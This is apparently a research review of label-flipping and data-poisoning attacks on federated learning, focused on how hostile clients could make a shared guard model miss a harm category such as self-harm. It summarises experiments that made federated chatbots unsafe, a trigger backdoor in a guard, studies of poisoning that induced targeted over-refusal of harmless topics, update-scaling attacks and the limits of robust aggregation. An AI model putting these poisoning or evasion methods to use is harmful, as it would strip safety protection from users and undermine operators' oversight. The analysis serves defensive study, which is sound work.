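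The third omission is local training. In practice clients take many steps before they send an update, so the average no longer equals a step on the pooled data. *Poison to Detect* (2025) gives the standard estimate, in which this gap grows with the square of the learning rate and the square of the number of local epochs (passes over the client's data). At a learning rate of 0.005 and four epochs, the product of the two squares is only 0.0004, but long local training could matter more. A client that trains until it fits its labels may shift the model almost as far with 50 false labels as with 200. In the example above, the outcome would then depend less on the number of texts (400 against 1,000) and more on the number of clients (four against five).

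Some evidence suggests that the way false labels are spread across clients matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, with the overall share of flipped labels held fixed. Some models were more robust when a few clients flipped many labels, and others when many clients flipped a few, whereas the formula would predict no difference. These attacks did not target a particular class.

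Finally, the formula assumes that every client takes part in every round. If the server picked five of the 50 clients at random, the balance would change from round to round:

| Clients in the round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| No one with self-harm texts | 35% |
| Hostile clients but no honest specialist | 29% |
| Honest specialists but no hostile client | 22% |
| Both | 13% |

In most rounds where anyone trains on the category, only one side is present. The model would swing between the two, and its final recall would depend partly on which side took part last.

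### The first measurements, on images

Tolpegin and colleagues ran the experiments usually cited for targeted label flipping in 2020. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained for 200 rounds, with five of the 50 clients taking part in each, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the loss in recall for the attacked class, in percentage points.

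| False label | 4% hostile | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trousers as dresses | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Shirts as T-shirts | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

With 30 percent of the clients hostile, about 30 percent of the dogs carried false labels. The formula still gives a 0.7 probability of "dog" for a dog picture that a clean model recognises with certainty, yet recall fell by almost 50 points. Two of the complications above probably explain much of the drop. Even the clean model missed nearly a third of the dogs, so it must have been unsure about many others, and a modest number of false labels was enough to make the poisoned model miss those too. Random selection also gave hostile clients a majority in about 15 percent of rounds.

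The attack left recall for most other classes almost unchanged. In one set of runs, labelling aeroplanes as birds lowered recall for aeroplanes by 6.3 points and raised it for birds by 1.6 points. The changes in the other eight classes added up to 0.3 points. Across all six pairs of classes, this total never exceeded 0.34 points. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that the attack would be even harder to notice in a model with 100 classes.

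They also found that the pairs the clean model often confused were not the easiest targets, contrary to their expectation. The clean model took 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet the attack on aeroplanes was often more damaging. This suggests that vulnerable categories are hard to identify from a clean model's mistakes. It doesn't refute the idea in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, because similarity to the model and frequency of confusion are different measures.

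### Text classifiers

The most detailed results on text come from *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), which trained a spam filter on 52,692 messages, half of them spam. The model was multilingual BERT, a text encoder with 167 million parameters. Hostile clients swapped the labels "spam" and "not spam" in both directions, so the attack targeted the whole model.

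The experiments varied both the share of hostile clients and the share of labels each one flipped, so a few clients flipping many labels can be compared with many clients flipping few, at the same overall share of false labels. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The shares of false labels are approximate because clients held different amounts of data.

| False labels overall | 200 clients, hostile ones flip everything | 200 clients, 40% hostile, each flips a part | 20 clients, hostile ones flip everything |
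|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | Not tested | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 45.8 | 20.0 |

The first two columns of results are fairly close, so the overall share of false labels seems to have mattered more than the number of clients supplying them. The gap at 20 percent is well within the reported variation. The losses at 30 percent are much larger than the formula would suggest, given that 70 percent of the labels were still correct. The clients trained for two epochs per round, their datasets differed in size and, in the larger federation, the server picked only 20 of the 200 clients each round. Any of these could have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

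The result for 40 percent hostile clients is harder to believe. Accuracy in the larger federation fell from 98.58 percent to zero. The poisoned model would have to be wrong about every message in the test set, while random guessing would get half of them right.

The paper concludes that poisoning by a realistic 5 percent of clients has a negligible effect. That is fair for spam as a whole, since honest clients hold plenty of both spam and ordinary messages. Applying the 5 percent figure to a rare harm category would be risky. In the example with four specialists, false labels make up 2 percent of all the data but 71 percent of the self-harm examples.

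Jebreel and colleagues tested flipping labels in one direction, which is closer to what an attacker would do to a moderation model. Twenty clients trained a 12-million-parameter model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the hostile clients labelled positive reviews as negative. They measured how much accuracy on positive reviews varied during training, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. With plain averaging, this was 0.10 without an attack, 0.15 with two hostile clients and 0.35 with eight. This measures instability, not the final loss of recall. With only two classes, the experiment also can't show whether the model would still have recognised other categories.

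### The share of the class matters more than the share of clients

Two of Jebreel and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits happen to test the formula, using the same measure of instability. In the first, 100 clients each held a random share of the data, and 40 of them labelled sevens as ones. In the second, each client held a single digit, so only ten clients had any sevens, and four of those ten labelled them as ones. The false labels covered about 40 percent of the sevens in both experiments, and the four clients had about the same relative effect as the 40. Instability rose to nearly three times its clean value each time, from 0.11 to 0.31 in the first experiment and from 0.27 to 0.77 in the second.

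Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this more directly in *Federated Art Chase*. They first trained a model centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch with 97.5 percent accuracy. All ten clients, which had uneven data, then trained only its last layer in each of 50 rounds. The hostile clients labelled circles as donuts. Because Perifanis and Pavlidis picked the hostile clients separately for each run, the run with five of them happened to have fewer poisoned circles than the run with three.

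| Hostile clients | Share of weight in the average | Share of circles with false labels | Probability of "circle" by the formula | Test circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| One | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.98 | 0.6% |
| Five | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.79 | 0.6% |
| Three | 34.3% | 64.3% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Ten | 100% | 100% | 0 | 97.8% |

Five hostile clients with half the total weight achieved nothing, while three with a third of the weight did some damage. In the run with three, overall accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 96.5 percent.

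The damage in that run was still much smaller than the formula implies, since with 64 percent false labels the model should have classified most circles as donuts. The model's earlier training is one likely reason. The share of misclassified circles was still rising slowly when training stopped, from 11.8 percent in round 40 to 12.6 percent in round 50. The test was also easy for the model, because 403 of the 500 test circles came from its original training set, whereas Perifanis and Pavlidis had given the clients drawings that it had trouble classifying. The model may not have treated the falsely labelled circles and the test circles as similar.

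Earlier training gave the model little protection when there were no honest clients to counter the attack. When all ten clients mislabelled their circles, the model misclassified more than half of the test circles by round 6 and more than 80 percent by round 7. Each setting ran only once, and classifying sketches is very different from moderation, but the number of hostile clients does not easily explain the order of the results.

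### Early attacks, late attacks and recovery

Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the attack took place. When hostile clients took part only in the first 75 of the 200 rounds, recall for the attacked class dropped, then recovered quickly after they left. It ended roughly where it would have been without an attack, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to get there.

Late attacks did more lasting harm because training ended before the model could recover. When the hostile clients joined only from round 75 onwards, recall jumped up and down with the number of them in each round. Three or four more hostile clients than in the previous round could lower it by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease could restore as much. The last round therefore made a large difference to the finished model:

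| False label | Final recall, hostile client in the last round | Final recall, only honest clients in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes as birds | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Dogs as cats | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trousers as dresses | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coats as shirts | 51.5% | 89.6% |

Attackers could also gain by being available more often than honest clients. Recall could fall by more than 20 points when hostile clients made up at least 10 percent of the federation and the server was more likely to pick them than honest clients in the late rounds. With fewer hostile clients, extra availability made little difference because there weren't enough of them to fill the places in each round.

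In a federation of ten organisations, a hostile member would normally take part in every round, including the last. The swings between rounds would mostly disappear, along with the chance recoveries, so the model would recover only after the other members noticed the problem and removed the hostile member.

Some later evidence suggests that removing malicious clients helps. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on the attacked class rose by 43 to 65 percent once the server excluded malicious and low-quality clients. The experiments used image and tabular data. Because the server also excluded low-quality honest clients, the gain doesn't show how fast a model recovers from false labels alone.

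Recovery also requires correct examples. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes an attack that targeted unusual examples. Honest updates erased its effect because honest clients held more of those examples than the attackers did. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, every class made up about a tenth of the honest data. In the example with 50 clients, the 400 honest texts about self-harm would make up only 0.9 percent of the data after the five hostile clients had left. Other things being equal, they would raise the score about one-eleventh as fast as a class with a tenth of the data.

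## What experiments on language-model safety have found

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment in which hostile clients make a federated guard model miss a category of harm. Such an experiment would have several clients train a guard together while some of them mislabel one category, and would measure recall in every category with and without the attack. Tolpegin and colleagues, and Perifanis and Pavlidis, ran experiments with this design, but their models recognised photographs, clothes and sketches instead of harmful content.

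Four studies are closer in subject, but all of them train models that write answers. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Ye and colleagues who studied hate speech, used hostile clients to make a shared chatbot unsafe in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on newer models and varied the share of hostile clients. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made a shared chatbot refuse harmless questions on chosen topics. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, measured the harm from toxic client data that nobody had planted.

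| Study | Model | Clients | Hostile share | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 10, three per round; also 50 and 100 | 30% | Safe replies to harmful requests |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 10, three per round | 20 to 50% | Safe replies to harmful requests |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 10, all in every round | 1 to 20% | Refusals on targeted and other topics |
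| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10, two per round | None, but 40% of prompts harmful | Successful attempts to get round refusals |

The closest attack on an actual guard model is in *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), though that guard was trained centrally rather than through federated learning. Poisoning about 1 percent of its training data made it miss up to 96 percent of harmful inputs that contained a trigger. Because the misses depended on the trigger, the attack is a backdoor rather than category erasure.

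### Making a shared chatbot unsafe

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses so that it learns to answer requests. Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data: normal data, in which ordinary instructions get helpful responses; aligned data, in which harmful instructions get harmless responses, such as refusals; and unaligned data, in which harmful instructions get responses that comply. Honest clients hold normal and aligned data, while hostile clients train on unaligned data. The attack is data poisoning because the hostile clients otherwise follow the training procedure.

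In the main experiments, each of the ten clients had 500 pairs. The seven honest clients took theirs from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The three hostile clients used either BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people had marked the unsafe answers, or MaliciousGen, which the researchers generated with another language model. After 100 rounds of LoRA training with FedAvg, the researchers gave the shared model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They checked the replies with MD-Judge, a guard model that reads a request and its reply, and the table gives the percentage it judged safe.

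| Honest clients' data | No attack | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 66.2 | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| WildChat | 43.3 | 12.3 | 5.8 |

The largest fall is 54.8 percentage points, which is severe, though the paper's abstract gives an example of 70 percent. The measured damage also depends on how the replies are judged. A simpler test that looks for set phrases in the reply gave 82.9 percent for the clean model trained with LMSYS-Chat and 43.3 percent after the attack with MaliciousGen, a fall of about 40 points.

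The attacks hardly changed the chatbot's general usefulness. On MT-Bench, a standard test of how well a chatbot answers ordinary questions, the model trained with LMSYS-Chat scored 4.19 both without an attack and after the attack with MaliciousGen. The largest drop was from 4.75 to 4.40, for the model trained with WildChat. An operator who checked only the quality of the chatbot's answers could easily have missed the attack, much as one who checks only a moderation model's overall accuracy can miss its failure on a small category.

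The three hostile clients, out of ten, probably held most of the safety-relevant examples. Together they had 1,500 harmful requests with compliant answers. The honest clients had 3,500 conversations, most of them presumably about ordinary matters. If 5 percent of those conversations contained a harmful request and a refusal, there were 175 refusals against 1,500 compliant answers, and the hostile clients held 90 percent of the relevant examples. To match them, the honest clients would have needed refusals in 43 percent of their conversations. The balance formula for a guard with one output does not apply exactly to a model that writes text, but it suggests the same conclusion.

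The damage depended little on the size of the federation. When 30 percent of clients were hostile, the share of safe replies fell from 56.0 to 11.4 percent with 50 clients and from 54.6 to 9.4 percent with 100. This fits the idea that the attacker's share of the examples matters more than the number of clients supplying them, at least when each client holds the same amount of data.

### Two hostile clients in ten

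Tao and colleagues used the same four datasets and the same setup of ten clients with 500 examples each, but changed the models and varied the number of hostile clients from two to five. Their preliminary study, which used plain FedAvg, shows most clearly how damage grows with the share of hostile clients. The table shows the percentage of replies that MD-Judge rated safe when the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat.

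| Hostile clients | Llama3.1-8B, BeaverTails | Llama3.1-8B, MaliciousGen | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 75.8 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Two | 20.8 | 16.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 |
| Three | 14.8 | 12.3 | 44.2 | 31.4 |
| Four | 7.3 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 19.0 |
| Five | 7.7 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 13.7 |

Llama3.1-8B lost most of its safety when the first two hostile clients were added. Qwen2.5-7B declined more gradually and still gave safe replies to two thirds of the requests after the weakest attack. With WildChat as the honest data, two hostile clients using BeaverTails lowered Llama's safety score from 53.9 to 10.6 percent and Qwen's from 95.0 to 51.9 percent. Qwen was much safer than Llama before the attack, which may have helped it resist, but the experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the models. The experiment does show that a result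 for one model does not reliably predict the result for another, even with a similar size and the same data.

The server picked three clients at random each round, so with two hostile clients, 47 percent of rounds had only honest participants. Those rounds did not undo the damage to Llama, probably because recovery requires correct examples and ordinary conversations contain few refusals.

The attack was again not visible in the usefulness scores. As the number of hostile clients increased from zero to five, Llama's MT-Bench score in the runs with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails rose from 2.72 to 3.34, while Qwen's stayed between 4.97 and 5.17.

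For a small federation of organisations, the study's main limitation is that its smallest attack had two hostile members in ten. It did not test a single dishonest member, who could act without a conspiracy. Llama's steep initial fall suggests that one hostile client might do considerable damage, but Qwen's results are inconclusive on this point.

### Are flipped labels easier to spot?

Ye and colleagues argue that harmful question-and-answer data is harder to detect than flipped labels. Flipped labels contradict the honest clients' labels, and the server may be able to detect that conflict in the clients' updates. When clients train a chatbot, honest and hostile clients both teach it to follow instructions and answer in detail, even though the hostile clients' examples contain harmful requests, so their updates should look alike.

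In one experiment, six honest clients and four hostile ones held data from five datasets, with two clients per dataset. In round 100, the researchers compared every pair of updates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two updates point in the same direction. The honest and hostile clients did not form separate clusters.

The argument has a gap even for chatbots. An honest client with aligned data trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which contradicts a malicious client that trains it to comply. Training on harmful answers serves the same goal as honest training only to the extent that the honest clients train on ordinary requests. The more refusals the honest clients' data contains, the more the attack resembles label flipping.

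Tao and colleagues found evidence against the claim that the updates look alike. They could separate honest from hostile LoRA updates in the first layer of both of their models, and they built a detector based on this difference. The two findings may both be right. Cosine similarity compares whole updates, so everything else the clients teach the model can hide a small but consistent difference. Tao and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate updates already marked as honest or hostile. It can find a difference that an overall comparison misses, but it requires those marked examples. Timing may also matter, since their detector became less precise in later rounds, and Ye and colleagues made their comparison in round 100.

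The hostile labels in a poisoned guard model contradict the honest ones, so Ye and colleagues' original argument does not apply to an attacker who flips a guard's labels. Much of the attack could still be hard to detect, more because of uneven data than because of a shared goal.

One reason is that only clients with examples of the category can contradict the attacker. In the earlier example with 50 clients, only the four specialists push the model to flag certain texts, and they are outnumbered by the five hostile clients pushing it not to. The server cannot determine from this disagreement alone which group is right.

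A hostile client that mislabels 200 of its 1,000 texts and labels the other 800 correctly shares most of the honest clients' training goal. Comparing complete updates may therefore barely reveal the conflict, as in Jebreel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Their model had a separate output for each class, which made the conflict easier to locate. It would be harder to locate in a guard that has a single output for "harmful" and no separate one for self-harm.

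### Steering one topic and leaving the rest

The best evidence that an attacker can target a narrow subject in a federated language model comes from work on over-blocking. Al Mamun and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse harmless requests about men, the US Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers, while answering other requests normally. Category erasure instead makes a moderation model miss harmful content, but both attacks depend on changing one area of behaviour without changing the others.

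In the federated version, every client started from Llama2-7B and had 500 examples. The honest clients used Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses, with 3 percent of their examples devoted to safety. The hostile client's examples showed refusals of requests about the chosen topic. All ten clients took part in each of the 30 rounds, and the server used FedAvg. The results below are averages over the four topics, with the central version in the first row for comparison.

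| Training | Poison | Refusals on targeted topics | Refusals on other harmless topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, four models | 12% of examples | 87.8 to 90.5% | About 2% |
| Federated, data poisoning | 10% of clients | 58.8% | Below 10% |
| Federated, model poisoning | 10% of clients | 66.3% | Below 10% |

The data-poisoning row is probably the most relevant result in this literature for an organisation in a federation of ten. A tenth of the clients made the chatbot refuse more than half of the requests on the chosen topics, without controlling the server or changing the training procedure. Model poisoning, in which the client also changed what its local training rewarded, was somewhat more effective. Refusals on the targeted topics rose as the share of hostile clients increased from 1 to 20 percent. The shares below 10 percent presumably come from larger federations, since one client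 in ten is already 10 percent.

The attack was selective, though less so than in central training. Al Mamun and colleagues report that data poisoning produced a gap of about 49 points between the answer rates for a targeted group and for comparable groups. If the refusal rate for the targeted group was 58.8 percent, the rate for comparable groups was about 10 percent. Under model poisoning, the corresponding rate for comparable groups was about 6 percent. Testing each category separately might reveal a loss of that size in neighbouring categories, but an average could easily hide it.

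In the central experiments, narrower targets required fewer poisoned examples. When 2 percent of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68 percent of requests on the chosen topics and Llama3.1-8B refused about 72 percent. When Al Mamun and colleagues restricted the target to the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2 percent of the data, or 20 examples, was enough to produce refusal rates of 73 and 76 percent. This agrees with the balance formula for label flipping and suggests that an attacker could target part of a harm category, such as one type of fraud. Recall for fraud as a whole might fall only a little.

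Later training on an unrelated subject weakened the refusals but did not eliminate them. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 epochs, it still refused 26 percent of requests about the Democratic Party, 27 percent of those about men, 19 percent of those about gamers and 20 percent of those about lawyers. A federation that expelled a hostile member and kept training on its usual data might face the same problem.

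### Toxic data that nobody planted

This kind of damage can happen without hostile intent. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, point out that clients' training data may contain harmful content, and that combining the resulting models can spread unsafe behaviour to every participant. Zhu and colleagues call it unintended data poisoning when clients train on private chats, emails or web pages without knowing that some of the material is toxic.

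Their experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, so that the preferred response becomes more likely. The benign examples came from a public set of ordinary instructions, and the toxic ones came from two public collections of harmful prompts. In one of these collections, the researchers swapped the marks so that the harmful response became the preferred one. About 40 percent of the roughly 16,000 prompts were harmful.

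After 100 rounds of training, a program that repeatedly rewrites a question until the shared model answers it succeeded on 77.0 percent of 100 harmful questions from AdvBench. That figure includes any weakness the model had before training. Zhu and colleagues propose a filter on each client's device to prevent the damage.

The experiment gives little evidence of how often such accidents would happen. The researchers chose the 40 percent figure, and they simulated innocent users by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, which amounts to label flipping. A person whose inbox contains hate mail does not usually mark hateful replies as the better ones. The simulation does show that mistaken labels affect training in the same way as malicious ones. For a guard, the more realistic accident is an honest specialist client that misreads the policy. If a crisis line labelled all messages about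 past self-harm as safe because it considered them part of recovery, its labels would have the same effect on the shared model as deliberately false ones.

### From writing answers to assigning labels

Several features of these experiments also apply to guard models. The clients trained LoRA matrices and the server averaged them, as it would in a federation that fine-tuned a guard. Llama3.1-8B is about the size of Llama Guard 3, and both are language models that were trained further for a particular purpose. The experiments show that a few clients can change the behaviour of a model this large through small updates. This was not obvious from the studies of image classifiers, most of which trained much smaller networks from scratch.

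The size of the effect is harder to apply to moderation models, because honest training affects them and chatbots differently. Most of a chatbot's training data trains it to comply with requests. In Al Mamun and colleagues' federation without an attacker, the shared chatbot scored only 38.5 for safety when no client included safety examples, but 95 when 3 percent of each client's examples, or about 15 out of 500, were about safety. An attacker who wants compliance is therefore reinforcing the effect of most of the honest data, and only a small number of examples counteract the attack.

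A guard has no comparable tendency to comply, and honest clients train it to separate harmful from harmless text. If those clients hold plenty of examples of the target category, the guard would probably be damaged less than the chatbots were by the same number of hostile clients. The figures from Ye and colleagues and from Tao and colleagues are better read as a warning about what is possible than as an estimate of how much recall a guard would lose.

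In the same baseline, only about 150 correct examples among 5,000 accounted for the difference between 38.5 and 95. If guards respond similarly, a modest number of correct labels could substantially improve detection of a rare category, provided that false labels do not outnumber them.

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that making a chatbot refuse is easier than teaching it something new, because it can already refuse and only has to do so on another topic. The same reasoning favours an attacker who wants a guard to miss self-harm. The guard already labels most ordinary text as safe, and the false labels only extend that answer to more texts. An experiment would have to test whether the attack is as easy in a guard, since the honest clients' labels may oppose it more directly.

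### From general damage to one category

Ye et al. and Tao et al. measured safety with one score for all harmful requests. A fall in that score from 76 to 21 percent could mean that the model became less safe across all categories, or that it failed completely on some and still refused requests in others. Their main results do not separate categories, so they cannot show that an attacker could remove protection against fraud while leaving protection against violence intact.

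The experiments hint that damage to a chatbot would be difficult to confine to chosen categories of harm. The hostile clients' examples came from a different collection than the AdvBench test questions, yet the damage carried over. If training on some harmful answers makes a chatbot more willing to give others, an attack on one category would spill into the rest and become easier to notice. A moderation model's training data limits this spillover, because a hostile client that mislabels only self-harm still labels fraud and violence correctly, which helps preserve those categories. In the image experiments, recall for most other classes barely changed, which suggests that this can work.

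Al Mamun and colleagues' results come closest to connecting these two bodies of evidence, because they cover a language model, federated training, a chosen topic and separate figures for other topics. But the targets were harmless subjects, such as gamers or lawyers, and the honest clients had little reason to hold many examples about them, so the hostile client may have faced almost no opposition. In a guard model, honest clients would normally hold at least some correct labels for every category in the policy, and the outcome would depend on how many.

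None of the three attack studies varied how data was divided among honest clients in its main federated experiments. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues gave every client 500 examples and, in the runs reported above, drew all the honest clients' data from the same source. Al Mamun and colleagues also used 500 examples per client and describe the mix of instruction types as similar across clients. None of these federations had a specialist client, so no category depended on one honest participant. The balance formula suggests that such a category would be the most exposed, but the available language-model experiments do not test that prediction.

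## Limiting the weight of each client

A server that can't see the clients' labels can still limit how far each client moves the shared model. Plain FedAvg sets no such limit. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that adds up updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary updates, because that client can make the sum equal any value.

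A client can gain influence by reporting more training examples than other clients or by sending a larger update. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that a client can easily inflate its example count by generating data or copying what it has. A server can prevent a client from gaining influence this way by giving every client the same weight, but this also reduces the influence of an honest specialist with a lot of data.

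### Scaled-up updates and norm clipping

Suppose an attacker, client 1, receives the model $w_t$ and wants the server to end up with another model, $w^*$. FedAvg will multiply its update by $n_1/n$, so the attacker enlarges the update by the inverse of that factor:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{n}{n_1}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

The two factors cancel, so the new shared model is $w^*$ plus the other clients' contributions. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that these contributions are small once training has nearly converged, so the result is close to $w^*$. With ten equal clients the enlargement factor is 10, which makes the update conspicuously long.

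Norm clipping removes the extra length. The norm $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the server sets an upper bound $M$ on it:

$$\Delta_k' = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

Clipping leaves updates shorter than $M$ unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length $M$ without changing their direction. In a federation of ten equally weighted clients, one client can then move the model by at most $M/10$ per round. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, but it has to choose $M$, and setting $M$ too low slows down honest training.

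Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Thirty clients trained in each round, including one hostile client that tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90 percent of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected accuracy on the main task. A bound of 5 didn't stop it unless the server also added a little random noise. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had found that the clipping and noise that stopped its backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The safe range for $M$ probably depends on the model and the data, and Sun and colleagues don't give a method for finding it.

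Attackers can also adapt to the bound on update length. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) reports a backdoor attack that succeeded under a tight bound, with few chances to take part in training. The median and Krum, which depend on more than the length of each update, mitigated the attack. The paper still describes clipping as necessary against extreme updates.

Clipping does very little to stop poisoning by false labels. In Jebreel and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a client's honest and poisoned updates were almost equally long, so any bound that left the honest update intact would have left the poisoned one almost unchanged. Clipping might even reduce the influence of honest specialists. The shared model makes more mistakes on their texts than on common ones, so their updates may be longer than other clients' and be shortened more.

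### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Several aggregation rules replace the average itself. Let $K$ be the number of clients, $b$ the largest number of attackers the server wants to withstand, and $x_{k,j}$ the value that client $k$ sends for parameter $j$. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately:

$$a_j = \operatorname{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{K,j})$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

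$$a_j = \frac{1}{K-2b} \sum_{k \in U_j} x_{k,j}$$

Both rules assume that fewer than half the clients are hostile. In these unweighted forms, they also ignore the number of examples a client reports, so a client gains nothing by inflating it. Only the trimmed mean needs a value for $b$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the trimmed mean has the tighter error bound, but the median's bound holds under weaker assumptions about the data.

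Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the score of client $k$ as

$$s_k = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

where $N_k$ contains the $K-b-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_k$. The server uses the single update with the lowest score. The rule requires $K \geq 2b+3$, so a federation of ten can allow for at most three attackers. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Krum itself discards the work of every other honest client, as *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) points out, so in any given round the guard trains only on the categories that one organisation happens to hold.

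Krum's proof also requires honest updates to resemble each other closely. With ten clients and $b = 2$, the condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* requires the typical distance between an honest update and the expected update to be less than a sixth of the expected update's length. *SpectralKrum* (2025) observes that uneven data violates this requirement. Updates from a crisis line and a bank's support desk, for example, would differ far too much to meet it.

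### Ten clients and one rare category

In a simple example, ten clients with equal weight train the guard, and raising one parameter helps it recognise self-harm. For that parameter, two specialists send +1, six clients without texts about self-harm send 0, and two attackers send −1.

The mean is 0 because the attackers cancel out the specialists. The median is also 0, as is the trimmed mean with two values cut at each end. Krum gives 0 too. With $b = 2$, it compares each client with its six nearest neighbours, so a client that sent 0 scores 1 and a client that sent +1 or −1 scores 5.

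Now suppose the two attackers are honest clients with no texts about self-harm and also send 0.

| Rule | Two clients send −1 | The same two send 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut at each end | 0 | 0 |
| Krum, two attackers assumed | 0 | 0 |

The guard now learns the category slowly under plain averaging, but it learns nothing from the specialists under any of the other rules, even though nobody is attacking.

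The same rules work well for common categories. If six clients send +1, two send 0 and two attackers send −1, the mean is 0.4, the trimmed mean 0.67 and the median 1. In general, on a parameter like this one, the trimmed mean preserves a category's updates only if the category has more than $b$ specialists, and the median does so only if about half the clients hold examples of it.

A cleverer formula can't get round the problem without extra information. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a standard definition of robustness. A rule with result $A$ withstands $b$ attackers if, for every group $S$ of $K-b$ clients with average $\bar{x}_S$,

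$$\lVert A - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \leq \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of clients in the group and $\kappa$ is a constant that should be as small as possible. The result must stay close to the average of any group that could be the honest one, and the allowed distance depends on how much that group's members differ. In the example without attackers, eight clients agree exactly on 0. The right-hand side is zero for that group, so the result must be 0 whatever the other two clients send. Any rule that meets this definition for two attackers in ten has to discard what only two clients know when the other eight agree.

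Unlike in the example, real clients without self-harm data don't all send exactly 0, because their other training moves the parameter a little. If their values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are no attackers, the median averages about 0.16 and the trimmed mean about 0.18, close to the plain mean of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the median averages only 0.03, so the specialists' signal is weakened most when the other clients' values are close together.

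Detecting a category also depends on many parameters, some of which other categories use too. Clients that train on threats may raise parameters that also help detect self-harm, so the model can keep part of its ability to detect self-harm. But a coordinate-wise rule may take each parameter from a different client, and the combined update may not match any client's training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weak assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of coordinate-wise rules exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For two LoRA matrices with 65,536 entries in total, $\sqrt{d}$ is 256.

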